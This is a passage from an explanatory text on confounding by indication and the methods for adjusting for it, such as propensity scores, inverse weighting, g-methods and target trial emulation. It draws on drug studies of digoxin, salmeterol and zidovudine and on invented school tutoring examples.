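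Suppose instead the question is whether the drug causes a dry cough, as one class of blood-pressure drugs does. High blood pressure does not make people cough, so the doctor's reason for prescribing is unrelated to who would have coughed anyway. Vandenbroucke (2008), in *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science*, gives the example of a rash after ampicillin in a patient who has never taken any penicillin. The doctor cannot foresee the rash and so cannot take it into account when prescribing, and researchers can therefore use records of ordinary care to measure how often it happens. He argues that for such unexpected effects, observational data can be as valid as data from randomized trials.

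A school could similarly use its records to learn whether being in a small tutoring group makes students catch more colds, provided that whatever made them weak at mathematics does not also make them prone to colds. It is harder to learn whether tutoring prevents dropout, because staff choose students they think may drop out.

A suspected side effect is hard to study when it is also the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Researchers may suspect that an asthma drug causes deaths from asthma, for example, but doctors prescribe the drug with the risk of such deaths in mind. The suspicion that tutoring causes dropout raises the same problem.

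Miettinen thought analysts usually could not adjust for the doctor's forecast, because the indication is a matter of degree and too complex and subtle to record. Deaths in childbirth are an example. In the United Kingdom in 2000–2002, 17.2 women died for every 100,000 who gave birth by caesarean section, compared with 4.8 per 100,000 after vaginal birth. An official inquiry reviewed each death and found that in most of the caesarean cases a serious complication had made the operation necessary. One woman's blood pressure was 110/60 early in pregnancy and rose to 220/120 in hospital, where she also had abdominal pain and protein in her urine. After the caesarean, a scan showed massive bleeding in her brain. An analyst whose data recorded only "high blood pressure" would match her with women who were never in danger. Adding her last reading would still leave out the pain, the baby's condition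 and how fast the pressure had climbed.

Miettinen concluded that studies of intended effects usually need randomization, which breaks the link between the forecast and the treatment. Vandenbroucke adds that the researchers must conceal the allocation, because a doctor who knows that the next patient will get a placebo may keep that patient out of the trial if they are very sick.

Some intended effects can be established without a trial. Intravenous glucose revives patients from a coma caused by low blood sugar so quickly and reliably that differences between patients could not explain the recoveries. Other effects don't need a trial because the indication is simple enough to record completely. A mother with Rh-negative blood can become sensitized to the blood of an Rh-positive baby, and an injection of immune globulin prevents this. Every such mother has the same reason for the injection,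 to the same degree, so Miettinen saw no confounding by indication in comparing mothers who got it with mothers who did not. Goldberger's result for children selected on a pretest depends on a similar condition, that the analyst knows how the children were selected.

### Terms that later writers ran together

Later writers used "confounding by indication" for almost any bias in a study of treatment. Some make a treatment look worse than it is and others make it look better, so it helps to distinguish them.

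In Miettinen's sense, the indication is the whole reason for treating, including whether the patient has the disease at all. People who take blood-pressure drugs may well have more strokes than untreated people with normal blood pressure. Comparing only people with the disease deals with that problem but leaves confounding by severity, in which sicker patients get more treatment or a stronger kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of insulin, which doctors often prescribe in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. Insulin can then appear to cause heart attacks. The article also describes doctors giving COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller, to patients prone to bleeding in the stomach or gut. This is an example of channelling, in which doctors give a drug to particular patients because of its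 reputation. Doctors regarded COX-2 inhibitors as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, so the drugs may look worse than the older ones in a comparison of bleeding rates. *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies* (Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues, 1999) uses "channeling bias" more loosely, as another name for confounding by indication.

Confounding by indication can also make a treatment look better than it is. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* describes both directions of bias in studies of flu vaccine. The vaccine looks less useful than it is when chronically ill people are more likely to get it, and more useful when healthier people are, which researchers call healthy vaccinee bias. In 12 studies that reported deaths from all causes, adjusting for age, illness and other differences raised the estimated benefit by 12%, so the bias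 against the vaccine seems to have been stronger in those studies. Voluntary tutoring could be biased in either direction, depending on whether worried or ambitious students sign up.

Confounding by contraindication arises when doctors have a reason to withhold a treatment. Aspirin can cause bleeding in the gut, so doctors avoid giving it to people who have bled before. Those people are likely to bleed again, and they end up in the comparison group, which makes aspirin look safer than it is. This is much easier to correct than confounding by indication, because the analyst can leave out everyone with an earlier bleed.

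In protopathic bias, the outcome has already begun when treatment starts, as with the lymphoma that doctors mistook for eczema. The timing of treatment can reveal this. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish cohort in which men who took diuretics, drugs that make the body lose water, died of prostate cancer at 2.61 times the rate of men who did not. The ratio was highest, at 3.17, among men who had used them at a low dose and for no more than a year before the end of follow-up. If diuretics caused these deaths, the ratio would more plausibly be highest after long use at high doses. It seems likelier that men who were already dying were given diuretics for swelling. The review classifies this as confounding by indication, and it is not a pure case of protopathic bias if doctors already knew about the cancer. Either way, an analyst can test the explanation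 by ignoring prescriptions from the last year or two before death.

### Digoxin, where the trials removed the apparent harm

Researchers have studied the heart drug digoxin both with and without randomization. *Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 52 studies covering 621,845 patients and pooled the results on deaths separately for each type of study. A risk ratio of 1 means that patients died equally often with and without digoxin.

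| Type of study | Analyses | Patients | Risk ratio for death with digoxin (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational, unadjusted | 33 | 331,935 | 1.76 (1.57–1.97) |
| Observational, adjusted | 22 | 245,049 | 1.61 (1.31–1.97) |
| Observational, matched on the estimated chance of getting digoxin (propensity score) | 13 | 414,604 | 1.18 (1.09–1.26) |
| Randomized trials | 7 | 8,406 | 0.99 (0.93–1.05) |

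Doctors had learned to use digoxin in sicker patients. Patients who took it were on average 2.4 years older than those who did not, and more of them had diabetes. Far more also took diuretics, a sign of worse heart failure. Digoxin appeared more dangerous in observational studies where the two groups differed more in their use of diuretics.

Each row of the table pools different studies, so the patients differ from row to row as well as the adjustment. All seven trials enrolled patients with heart failure, whereas the observational studies also covered other conditions. Some of the gap between 1.76 and 0.99 may therefore come from the mix of patients. But observational results conflict even for the type of heart failure that the largest trial studied. *Association is not causation*, a review of heart-failure research, counted ten such estimates, of which five suggested harm, four no effect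 and one a benefit.

That trial, run by the Digitalis Investigation Group and known as DIG, also allows an observational comparison among the same patients, because some had been taking digoxin before they joined. NHS's *Digoxinmortality randomized vs observational comparison in the DIG trial* summarises an analysis that compared these earlier users with the other participants. The earlier users fared markedly worse, and adjusting for the trial's detailed medical records did not remove the difference.

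The randomized comparison gave quite different results. *Digoxin Revisited* (Saad, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,800 patients over an average of 37 months. Of those assigned to digoxin, 34.8% died, against 35.1% of those on placebo, and 26.8% were hospitalized with worsening heart failure, against 34.7% on placebo. NHS's *Effectiveness and Safety of Digoxin among Contemporary Adults*, an observational study of newly diagnosed patients, did not find this benefit. After adjustment, patients on digoxin were hospitalized for heart failure at about the same rate as the others (a ratio of 1.05) and died at a 72% higher rate.

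Two trials that reported in 2025 and 2026 tested digoxin or its close relative digitoxin alongside modern heart drugs. Saad and colleagues report that across these trials and DIG, which together cover 9,013 patients, the drugs reduced episodes of worsening heart failure by about a quarter. The ratio for deaths was 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.04. That interval is consistent with a small effect in either direction, but not with the excess of deaths in the observational studies.

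Confounding can occur even in a randomized trial. In a later analysis of the DIG trial, men with high blood levels of digoxin had a death rate 11.8 percentage points above that of men on placebo, while men with low levels had a rate 6.3 points below it. Doctors now aim for the lower levels, which may be wise, but the blood levels were not assigned at random. The kidneys clear most of the drug, so failing kidneys raise its level, and they also make death more likely.

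### Salmeterol, where the trial confirmed the harm

Salmeterol is an inhaled drug that keeps the airways open for many hours. Researchers in the Wessex region of England compared 48 patients who entered intensive care with asthma in 1992 with 185 patients admitted to the same hospitals with less dangerous attacks. Patients prescribed salmeterol had 2.32 times the risk of a near-fatal attack. But among patients hospitalized for asthma in the previous year, the ratio was only 1.42. Doctors had prescribed salmeterol about three times as often to these patients as to others. The researchers concluded that the excess risk was mostly due to confounding by severity and that salmeterol was unlikely to increase deaths, at least through near-fatal attacks.

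This was a reasonable reading, but the interval around 1.42 ran from 0.49 to 4.10, so the data were compatible with salmeterol either halving the risk among these patients or quadrupling it.

*The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (2006) settled much of the question. It randomly assigned people with asthma to salmeterol or placebo, on top of their usual treatment, for 28 weeks. The organisers stopped it after an interim analysis of 26,355 people, because of worrying results among African Americans and difficulty in recruiting. There were 50 respiratory deaths or life-threatening events on salmeterol and 36 on placebo, a difference that chance could explain. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the differences in respiratory deaths alone (24 on salmeterol and 11 on placebo) and in deaths from asthma (13 and 3).

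Public Citizen's *Letter in the Lancet* objected to an analysis that also counted events from the six months after the trial treatment ended. Including those events reduced the relative risk of asthma death from 4.33 to 2.50, and the interval no longer excluded 1. The objection is sound, because any harm from the drug is likely to fade once people stop taking it.

Doctors in Wessex gave salmeterol to sicker patients, and evidence of this had been a reason to discount the possibility that the drug itself was harmful. But in the trial, salmeterol also raised the risk of dying from asthma.

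A trial does not by itself explain why a harm occurred. *New approach to intermittent and mild asthma therapy* reports that nine of the 13 people who died were not using inhaled steroids when they started salmeterol. Steroids treat the inflammation behind asthma, while salmeterol relaxes the airways and may have made patients feel better as their disease got worse. In response, experts recommended drugs of this type only in combination with steroids. The trial is therefore better evidence against salmeterol on its own than against the combination.

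### Restricting the comparison

When no trial exists, some study designs reduce confounding by indication without a detailed model of how doctors choose treatments. Psaty and colleagues illustrated two of these designs with data from an American health plan. They compared patients on blood-pressure drugs who had had a first heart attack with similar patients who had not.

Beta-blockers treat angina, which is chest pain from heart disease, as well as high blood pressure, so patients on beta-blockers might include more people with heart disease than patients on diuretics. Their risk of a heart attack was 1.26 times that of patients on diuretics. Among patients with no cardiovascular disease, the ratio was 1.00, which suggests that the excess came from the patients with angina, not from the drug. For another class of drugs, calcium channel blockers, the same restriction reduced the ratio only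 from 1.87 to 1.50, so heart disease could not explain all of the difference.

Restriction works if the records accurately show who has the indication, and if nothing else related to risk guided the choice of treatment within the restricted group. The result applies only to that group. A school could restrict its comparison to students whom teachers referred for failing algebra, some of whom went without tutoring because no places were left.

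### Comparing two active treatments

Another way to keep the indication constant is to compare two drugs that doctors use for the same conditions. Beta-blockers and calcium channel blockers both treat angina and high blood pressure. Patients on calcium channel blockers had 1.78 times the heart-attack risk of patients on beta-blockers, or 1.57 times after adjusting for cardiovascular disease and other risk factors.

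This design assumes that the choice between the two drugs had nothing to do with how ill the patient was. The comparison would be misleading if doctors reserved calcium channel blockers for the sickest patients. Psaty and colleagues calculated that, to explain the result, an unrecorded factor present in 20% of patients would need to multiply the odds of a heart attack by five and the odds of getting a calcium channel blocker by four. Smoking and existing cardiovascular disease each roughly doubled the risk of a heart attack in these data. A single unknown factor that strong seems unlikely, although several weaker ones could together have the same effect. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, guidance from February 2026, is suitably cautious, stating that an active comparator "may reduce" confounding by indication.

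Comparing two drugs does not show whether either is better than nothing. In the 1980s, researchers in New Zealand linked asthma deaths to fenoterol, an inhaled drug that relieves attacks. A later study found that the risk of death rose with the dose of fenoterol, and rose in much the same way with albuterol, a similar drug. Many specialists took heavy use of either drug to be a marker of severe asthma. But the same pattern would appear if both drugs were dangerous in large amounts. *A Case-control Study of Asthma Death and Life-threatening Attack* describes opinion as still divided, with some studies finding no link once they adjusted for severity and others finding that adjusting for it made little difference. A school that compares two tutoring programmes for the same kind of student might learn which is better, but not whether either reduces dropout.

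An analyst can also study the same treatment given for different reasons. Catalog of Bias describes a study of acid-reducing drugs and cancer of the oesophagus. Some patients took the drugs for conditions that raise the risk of this cancer, some for unrelated conditions, and others for conditions associated with a lower risk. Cancer was more common among users in all three groups, which makes the indication a less likely explanation. This reasoning holds only if the groups do not share some other source of risk. The closest equivalent in schools would be to look separately at students who got tutoring because of low marks, a long illness or a move from another country.

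### Using differences in doctors' habits

Doctors with similar patients often differ in how readily they prescribe. Suppose that two clinics have patients with the same average risk, and that a patient's address decides which clinic they attend. One clinic prescribes a drug to 60% of its patients and the other to 30%. In the first clinic 17% of all patients die, and in the second 20%. The effect of the drug is then:

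(17 − 20) / (0.60 − 0.30) = −10 percentage points

The analyst compares everyone at one clinic with everyone at the other, including those who never got the drug, so it no longer matters that each clinic gives the drug to its sickest patients. Per 100 patients, the first clinic has 30 more prescriptions and three fewer deaths, or one death avoided for every ten extra prescriptions. Statisticians call the clinic an instrumental variable because it influences who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome.

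That definition relies on two strong assumptions, that the clinics' patients have the same underlying risk and that the clinics do not differ in anything else that affects survival, such as how closely they monitor patients. The usual interpretation also requires that the first clinic would treat everyone the second would. The result then describes only the patients whose treatment depends on which clinic they attend, and may not hold for those every doctor would treat.

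The division magnifies small departures from these assumptions. If the first clinic's patients had an underlying risk one point higher, the estimate would be wrong by 1/0.30, or 3.3 points. An instrumental variable analysis of records of chemotherapy for breast cancer did no better than ordinary regression, and a comparison with trial results suggested that much of the confounding remained.

The closest equivalent in a school is to compare counsellors who differ in how often they send students to tutoring, provided the school assigns students to counsellors by surname or another arbitrary rule. Comparing whole schools is riskier, because a school that offers more tutoring may also have better teachers or a different mix of students.

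### Recording the reason

All of these designs try to work around doctors' unrecorded reasons for treatment. Middelburg, Arbous and colleagues (2018), in *Personalization of medicine requires better observational evidence*, argue that hospitals should record those reasons instead. They say that doctors now have to justify their decisions with evidence, and that the test results behind those decisions are usually in a computer. Meanwhile, trials have become so expensive that most are too small to show which patients benefit.

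With the reasons on record, an analyst could compare patients whom doctors judged alike, much as comparing students at the same level of risk gave the right sign in the invented school. If doctors give blood transfusions to the patients they expect to gain most, the analyst could also use the reasons to check whether those patients do gain more.

DIG had unusually good medical records, but adjusting for them did not make the patients who had used digoxin before the trial comparable with the others, so we should not expect too much of adjustment. The records described the patients' condition but not why doctors had prescribed digoxin to some of them. School files usually leave out the teacher's reason for referring a student, too. Adding a line for it to the tutoring referral form, to be filled in before anyone knows how the student will fare, would take little effort and give a later analyst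 something to adjust for.

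## Adjusting for the reasons behind an intervention: propensity scores, weighting and repeated decisions, from 1983

Suppose a school does record why it refers students to tutoring, along with their marks, attendance and family circumstances. An analyst would like to compare tutored and untutored students who match on every recorded fact, but will find few such matches. Twenty yes-or-no facts define more than a million combinations, and most of the combinations that occur will contain only tutored students or only untutored ones.

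Miettinen doubted that anyone could measure a doctor's reasons well enough to adjust for them. In the same year, *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983) showed how to condense all the recorded reasons into one number. The propensity score is the probability that a person gets a treatment, given the pre-treatment information the analyst has recorded about that person. In a school, it models targeting by predicting who gets tutoring, whereas a risk score predicts who drops out. A student with an afternoon job may have a high risk score but a low propensity score for after-school tutoring.

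One number is enough because, as Rosenbaum and Rubin proved, treated and untreated people with the same propensity score have the same distribution of every recorded characteristic. Suppose a school has 100 students who attend poorly and 50 who are weak at mathematics, and tutors 30% of each. The tutored students then include 30 who attend poorly and 15 who are weak at mathematics, and the untutored students include 70 and 35. The tutored and untutored students have the same two-to-one mix, so the comparison is not distorted even if the two kinds of student have very different chances of dropping out.

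Analysts seldom know the true propensity score, so they estimate it, usually with a logistic regression that predicts who gets the treatment. Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Alternatives to randomized trials for estimating treatment effects*, point out that this lets analysts adjust for more variables when the treatment is more common than the outcome. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the outcome being modeled for each predictor. If 300 of 1,000 patients got a treatment and 30 died, a model of death can include the treatment and two other predictors, while a model of treatment can include about 30.

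The targeting model should leave out facts that affect who gets tutoring but have nothing to do with dropout, even when they would make it more accurate. One example is whether a student has a free period when the tutor is available. Including such facts pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves fewer comparable students and removes no confounding.

### Matching, stratifying and weighting

In the invented school of 1,000, the propensity score is 0.8 for high-risk students (160 of 200 tutored) and 0.05 for low-risk ones (40 of 800).

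In matching, an analyst pairs each tutored student with an untutored one who has the same score. There are only 40 untutored high-risk students, so if each student can appear in only one pair, 120 tutored students go unmatched. The other 80 tutored students and their matches give an average benefit of 5.5 percentage points, which is not the average for the whole school or for everyone who got tutoring. If the analyst uses each untutored high-risk student four times, every tutored student has a match, and the estimate is the 8.2-point average benefit to those who got tutoring.

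Matching excludes people from real studies in the same way. Newman and Kohn describe a study of 6,174 adults who had a heart scan, 2,310 of whom were taking aspirin. Aspirin users and non-users died at the same rate, 4.5%, so aspirin seemed to have no effect on survival. When the researchers matched users with non-users on the propensity score, the users survived better, but only 1,351 of them had a match. The result applies to people who were neither very unlikely nor almost certain to take aspirin.

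Matching also works less well when the groups are far apart. Rosenbaum and Rubin report simulations in which 50 treated people differed from the untreated by one standard deviation before matching. Matching removed about 90% of that difference when there were 200 untreated people to choose from, but only about two thirds when there were 100, because many of the matches were poor.

Stratifying keeps every student in the analysis. The analyst groups students with similar propensity scores, finds the difference between tutored and untutored students within each group, and averages the differences. In the invented school, the differences are −10 points for high-risk students and −1 point for low-risk students. Weighting these by each group's share of the school gives 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8 points, the average effect if every student got tutoring. Weighting them by each group's share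 of the tutored students gives −8.2 points again.

Rosenbaum and Rubin tried this on 1,515 patients with coronary artery disease, of whom 590 had bypass surgery and the rest took drugs. They sorted the patients by estimated propensity into five groups of 303. The top group had 234 surgical patients and the bottom group had 26. They then compared surgical and drug patients on 74 measurements taken before treatment, using a statistic that averages about 1 when only chance separates two groups. Its median fell from 10.9 to 0.2 once they compared patients within the five groups. Random assignment within those groups would have balanced the 74 measurements less closely, but it would also have tended to balance everything the hospital had not measured.

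In weighting, the analyst counts each tutored student 1/p times and each untutored student 1/(1 − p) times, where p is the propensity score. A low-risk student in the invented school had a 1 in 20 chance of getting a tutor, so each low-risk student who got one counts 20 times.

| | Students | Drop out | Weight | Weighted students | Weighted dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored, high-risk | 160 | 64 | 1.25 | 200 | 80 |
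| Tutored, low-risk | 40 | 1.6 | 20 | 800 | 32 |
| Not tutored, high-risk | 40 | 20 | 5 | 200 | 100 |
| Not tutored, low-risk | 760 | 38 | 1.05 | 800 | 40 |

After weighting, the tutored and untutored groups each represent the whole school, with 200 high-risk students and 800 low-risk ones. The dropout rate is 11.2% (112/1,000) with tutoring and 14% (140/1,000) without it. The difference of −2.8 points is the true average effect. The naive comparison gave +25.55 points.

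The estimate is right on average, but a few dropouts can change it a lot in a single school, because 40 tutored low-risk students stand in for 800. Each dropout among the 40 adds two percentage points to the estimated dropout rate with tutoring. If three dropped out instead of the average of 1.6, and everything else stayed the same, the estimated benefit would be zero. Three or more would drop out in about a fifth of such schools.

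### Hidden reasons and missing comparisons

These procedures give the right answer only under two conditions, which Rosenbaum and Rubin together called strong ignorability. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Everyone must also have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without it, a condition called overlap.

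Overlap fails when a school helps every student it flags. If all 200 places in the invented school went to high-risk students, no high-risk student would be left untutored, and the weight for an untutored high-risk student would be 1/(1 − 1), which is undefined. With a finely graded risk score, a regression may still produce a coefficient, but only by extending the pattern among unflagged students into a range where every student received help. A cut-off design suits such a school better. Where overlap fails only for some students, Newman and Kohn recommend treating them like patients whom a trial would exclude. If doctors are certain that a patient needs a drug, nobody can study what happens to similar patients without it.

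The other condition fails when a counsellor acts on information that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 of the 200 high-risk students have told the counsellor that they plan to leave. The counsellor finds tutors for 95 of them and for 65 of the other 100. Tutoring still lowers everyone's risk by 10 points.

| High-risk students | Tutored | Of whom drop out | Not tutored | Of whom drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
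| Plan to leave | 95 | 57 (60%) | 5 | 3.5 (70%) |
| Others | 65 | 13 (20%) | 35 | 10.5 (30%) |
| All | 160 | 70 (43.75%) | 40 | 14 (35%) |

The analyst sees only the bottom row. As before, the school tutored 160 of 200 high-risk students, so the scores and weights do not change. But the weighted dropout rates are now 11.95% with tutoring and 11% without, so a programme that helps every group appears to do slight harm. The tutored and untutored groups still match on everything in the records. Hernán and Robins write in *Causal Inference* that nobody can show empirically whether an observational study has this kind of hidden confounding.

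Comparisons with randomized trials have had mixed results. *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies* tested propensity scores on an American job-training programme that researchers had evaluated with an experiment. The resulting estimate came close to the experimental one, even though the comparison group came from outside the experiment. In the digoxin studies, matching on the propensity score left an apparent excess of deaths that was absent from the trials.

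Analysts also need to know what the intervention is. "Tutoring" might mean an hour a week with a qualified teacher or a session with a sixth-former in a noisy room, and the average effect across both does not describe either one. Effects can spill over from one student to another. Rosenbaum and Rubin assumed that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and noted that this could fail if people compete for resources. *Causal Inference* names educational programmes as a common setting for such interference. The 2.8-point estimate assumes that all 1,000 students get the same tutoring that 200 got, so a school that spread the same tutors over 1,000 students should expect a smaller effect.

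### When tutoring changes attendance

So far the school has made one decision about each student, but in practice schools make these decisions repeatedly. A student misses lessons, gets a tutor, starts attending again, loses the tutor to another student and starts missing lessons again. Attendance then influences whether the student gets tutoring and is also affected by it.

A second invented school has 1,600 students. In autumn it tutors 800 of them, chosen by lottery. By winter, 75% of the tutored students attend well, compared with 50% of the others. In spring the school tutors 80% of poor attenders and 20% of good ones, regardless of whether they were tutored in autumn. Among poor attenders, 40% drop out without spring tutoring and 35% with it. Among good attenders, 10% drop out without it and 5% with it. Autumn tutoring affects dropout only by improving attendance.

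If nobody got tutoring in either term, half the students would attend poorly and 25% of all students would drop out. If everyone got it in both terms, a quarter would attend poorly and 12.5% would drop out. A full year of tutoring therefore halves the dropout rate. The table leaves out the 920 students who got tutoring in only one term and shows those who got it in both or neither.

| Tutoring | Winter attendance | Students | Drop out | Weight | Weighted students | Weighted dropouts |
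|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | Good | 120 | 6 | 10 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Both terms | Poor | 160 | 56 | 2.5 | 400 | 140 |
| Neither term | Good | 320 | 32 | 2.5 | 800 | 80 |
| Neither term | Poor | 80 | 32 | 10 | 800 | 320 |

Without adjustment, 22.1% of the students who got tutoring all year drop out, compared with 16% of those who got none. Tutoring looks harmful because the spring places went mostly to students with poor attendance.

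Ignoring winter attendance gives the wrong estimate, but so does comparing students with the same winter attendance. In that comparison, the rates are 35% against 40% among poor attenders and 5% against 10% among good ones, a benefit of 5 points. The true benefit is 12.5 points. Autumn tutoring achieved the other 7.5 points by improving attendance, and holding attendance constant removes them from the estimate.

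*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives a further reason not to hold such a variable constant: doing so can create a new association between the intervention and the outcome. Take two groups of 200 students, one tutored in autumn and the other not. In each group, 100 students have trouble at home, which makes them attend poorly and gives them a 30% chance of dropping out. The other 100 have a 6% chance. Suppose tutoring improves attendance but doesn't change whether anyone drops out. Among the students with no trouble at home, 50 attend poorly in the untutored group and none do in the tutored group.

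In both groups 18% drop out, so the unadjusted comparison correctly shows no effect. But among poor attenders, the rate is 30% with tutoring and 22% without, so adjusting for attendance makes tutoring look harmful by eight percentage points. This happens because a student who attends poorly despite having a tutor must have trouble at home, while a poor attender without a tutor may not.

### Robins's methods

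James Robins published a general solution in 1986, now called the g-formula. It follows the order in which things happen. To find the dropout rate with tutoring in both terms, an analyst takes the attendance that follows autumn tutoring, then applies the dropout rates of students who had that attendance and got spring tutoring:

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 35% = 12.5%

The same steps without tutoring give 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. Attendance takes the values it would have under each plan, so its improvement counts as part of the benefit. In general, for autumn tutoring a and spring tutoring b:

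dropout rate under (a, b) = sum over attendance levels of [share with that attendance after a] × [dropout rate given a, that attendance and b]

The calculation also works for a rule, which is often what a school wants to evaluate. If the school tutored everyone in autumn and only poor attenders in spring, the dropout rate would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 35%, or 16.25%. This is 3.75 percentage points higher than if it tutored everyone all year, but the rule requires only a quarter as many spring places.

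Weighting gives the same answer. A student's weight is now 1 divided by the probability of receiving that student's whole history of tutoring. Someone who got tutoring in autumn (probability 0.5), attended well, and still got it in spring (probability 0.2) has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10. In the table, the weighted dropout rates are 200/1,600, or 12.5%, with tutoring all year and 400/1,600, or 25%, without it. The weights remove the link between attendance and later tutoring without holding attendance constant.

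With two terms there are four possible histories, but with ten monthly decisions there are 1,024, and few students will share any one of them. Analysts therefore describe how the outcome depends on the history with a simple equation, called a marginal structural model. For this school it is:

dropout rate = 25 − 7.5 × (autumn tutoring) − 5 × (spring tutoring)

A marginal structural model looks like an ordinary regression, but it describes what would happen if the school imposed each history on everyone. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, warn against confusing this model with weighting, which is only one way to estimate it. Robins also developed a third method, g-estimation, which Naimi (2016) explains relies on exposure being independent of potential outcomes. Roughly, the analyst looks for the effect size that, when subtracted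 from the tutored students' outcomes, leaves no link between tutoring and outcome among students with the same history.

The same loop occurs in other research on children and young people. In *Time-Varying Confounding*, Cintron, Glymour and Matthay (2021) use the example of housing subsidies and children's cognition. A family's income can affect whether it gets a subsidy, and a subsidy can affect its later income. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* describes how cannabis use may result from earlier drinking and influence both later drinking and the brain.

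### Zidovudine and the death rate of men with HIV

The best-known early application concerns zidovudine, one of the first HIV drugs. Doctors tended to start patients on it after their count of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys, had fallen. A low count also predicts death, and the drug affects later counts. Attendance is related to tutoring in the same way, since low attendance can prompt tutoring and predict failure, and tutoring can affect later attendance.

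*Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (Hernán, Brumback and Robins, 2000) uses data on 2,178 HIV-positive men from four American metropolitan areas, followed for a median of 69 months. During that time 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died. The hazard ratio compares the death rates of men on and off the drug, so a ratio above 1 suggests harm.

| Analysis | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
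|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 (3.0–4.3) |
| Adjusted for health at the start of the study | 2.3 (1.9–2.8) |
| Ordinary regression that also includes later health | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) |
| Marginal structural model, weighted for later health | 0.7 (0.6–1.0) |

When the analysis adjusted only for the men's health at the start, the drug appeared to more than double the death rate. Most of the reasons for starting the drug arose later, as the men's health declined. The weighted analysis adjusted for these reasons month by month, and the drug then appeared to lower the death rate.

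The ordinary regression that adjusts for later health has the same sign but no causal interpretation, as Hernán and colleagues explain. It compares men with equal current CD4 counts, though the drug may have affected those counts, and it does not adjust for whether they had taken zidovudine before. If the weighted estimate is right, the regression exaggerates the drug's overall benefit. In the school with two terms, the same kind of adjustment understated the benefit, so an analyst cannot assume the direction of the error.

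Two years into the study, the estimated probability of a man's treatment history ranged from 0.002 to 0.939, so weighting by its inverse could make one man count 500 times. Hernán and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the probability of the same history given only the man's health at the start. These "stabilized" weights ranged from 0.14 to 6.67. Stabilization barely changed the estimate, but without it the confidence interval was 30% wider and included the possibility of no benefit.

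The result still depends on having recorded every factor that both influenced the decision to start the drug and predicts death. Hernán and colleagues assumed this, though they admitted it would never be exactly true. The assumption was more plausible here than in most schools. Sterne, in *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, writes that HIV cohorts have done an excellent job of recording the factors that led people to start therapy. Doctors relied heavily on laboratory results, and the researchers examined the men every six months. A school counsellor who makes a decision after a talk in the corridor leaves no such record. But the methods remain in use where the data are good enough, and *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, from 2025, recommends them whenever past treatment may affect later confounders.

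### Imagining the trial

Errors about time can be as serious as confounding, and they can make a useless programme look effective. Suppose a school flags 400 students in September, and 40 of them leave before March. In March the school randomly selects 180 of the remaining 360 for tutoring. The tutoring has no effect, and 18 students from each half leave by the summer. An analyst who compares the tutored students with all the other flagged students finds dropout rates of 10% (18 of 180) and 26% (58 of 220).

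The 40 early leavers could not have been in the tutored group, because a student had to stay until March to get a tutor. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because in studies of death the treated patients must have survived until their treatment began. It makes tutoring look better than it is, while confounding by indication makes it look worse, so a study with both biases may be wrong in either direction.

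Newman and Kohn suggest imagining the randomized trial that the records are supposed to replace, an approach now known as target trial emulation. The analyst writes down who could have joined the trial, when they would have been assigned, which plans would have been compared, and when the counting of outcomes would have started. A trial of spring tutoring would enrol students who were still at school in March and count dropouts from then on. It could not define its control group as the students who never got a tutor later, because nobody would know in March who they were. With this design, both groups in the example have a dropout rate of 10%.

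The exercise also makes a vague question more precise. Didelez (2025) introduces causal methods by discussing how to formulate the question, using the target trial as one aid. "Does tutoring reduce dropout?" might become "Among ninth-graders who missed more than ten days by March, how much would eight weeks of tutoring reduce dropout by the following summer?" A more precise question does not remove the confounding from the counsellor's hidden reasons, because the students in the records were still not randomly assigned to tutoring.

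### Checks on hidden confounding

An analyst who cannot rule out a hidden factor can still work out how strong it would have to be. Suppose it multiplies the risk of dropout by A and is B times as common among tutored students as among the others. It can then inflate the ratio of their dropout rates by at most:

A × B / (A + B − 1)

If nobody in the school of 1,000 had recorded risk, an analyst could not observe how much confounding inflated the ratio of dropout rates, but could set a limit on it. High-risk students are 10 times as likely to drop out as low-risk ones, and 16 times as common among the tutored as among the untutored (80% against 5%), so the limit is (10 × 16)/(10 + 16 − 1), or 6.4. The naive ratio is 32.8/7.25, or 4.5, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.71, a reduction of 29%. The actual distortion is 41/7.25, or 5.7, which makes the true ratio 0.8. Greenland, Robins and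 Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, call this distortion the confounding risk ratio.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, reduces the two strengths to one. It is the smallest value that A and B must both reach to explain away an observed ratio R completely. For a ratio above 1:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For the naive ratio of 4.5, the E-value is about 8.5. This means a hidden factor could fully explain the ratio if its risk ratios with both tutoring and dropout were about 8.5. In this school, students' underlying risk exceeds 8.5 on both. A factor this strong would be extraordinary in a study of diet, but it is much less surprising where staff choose students because they expect them to drop out. Even a large E-value is therefore weak evidence that tutoring is harmful until an analyst compares it with what is known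 about targeting.

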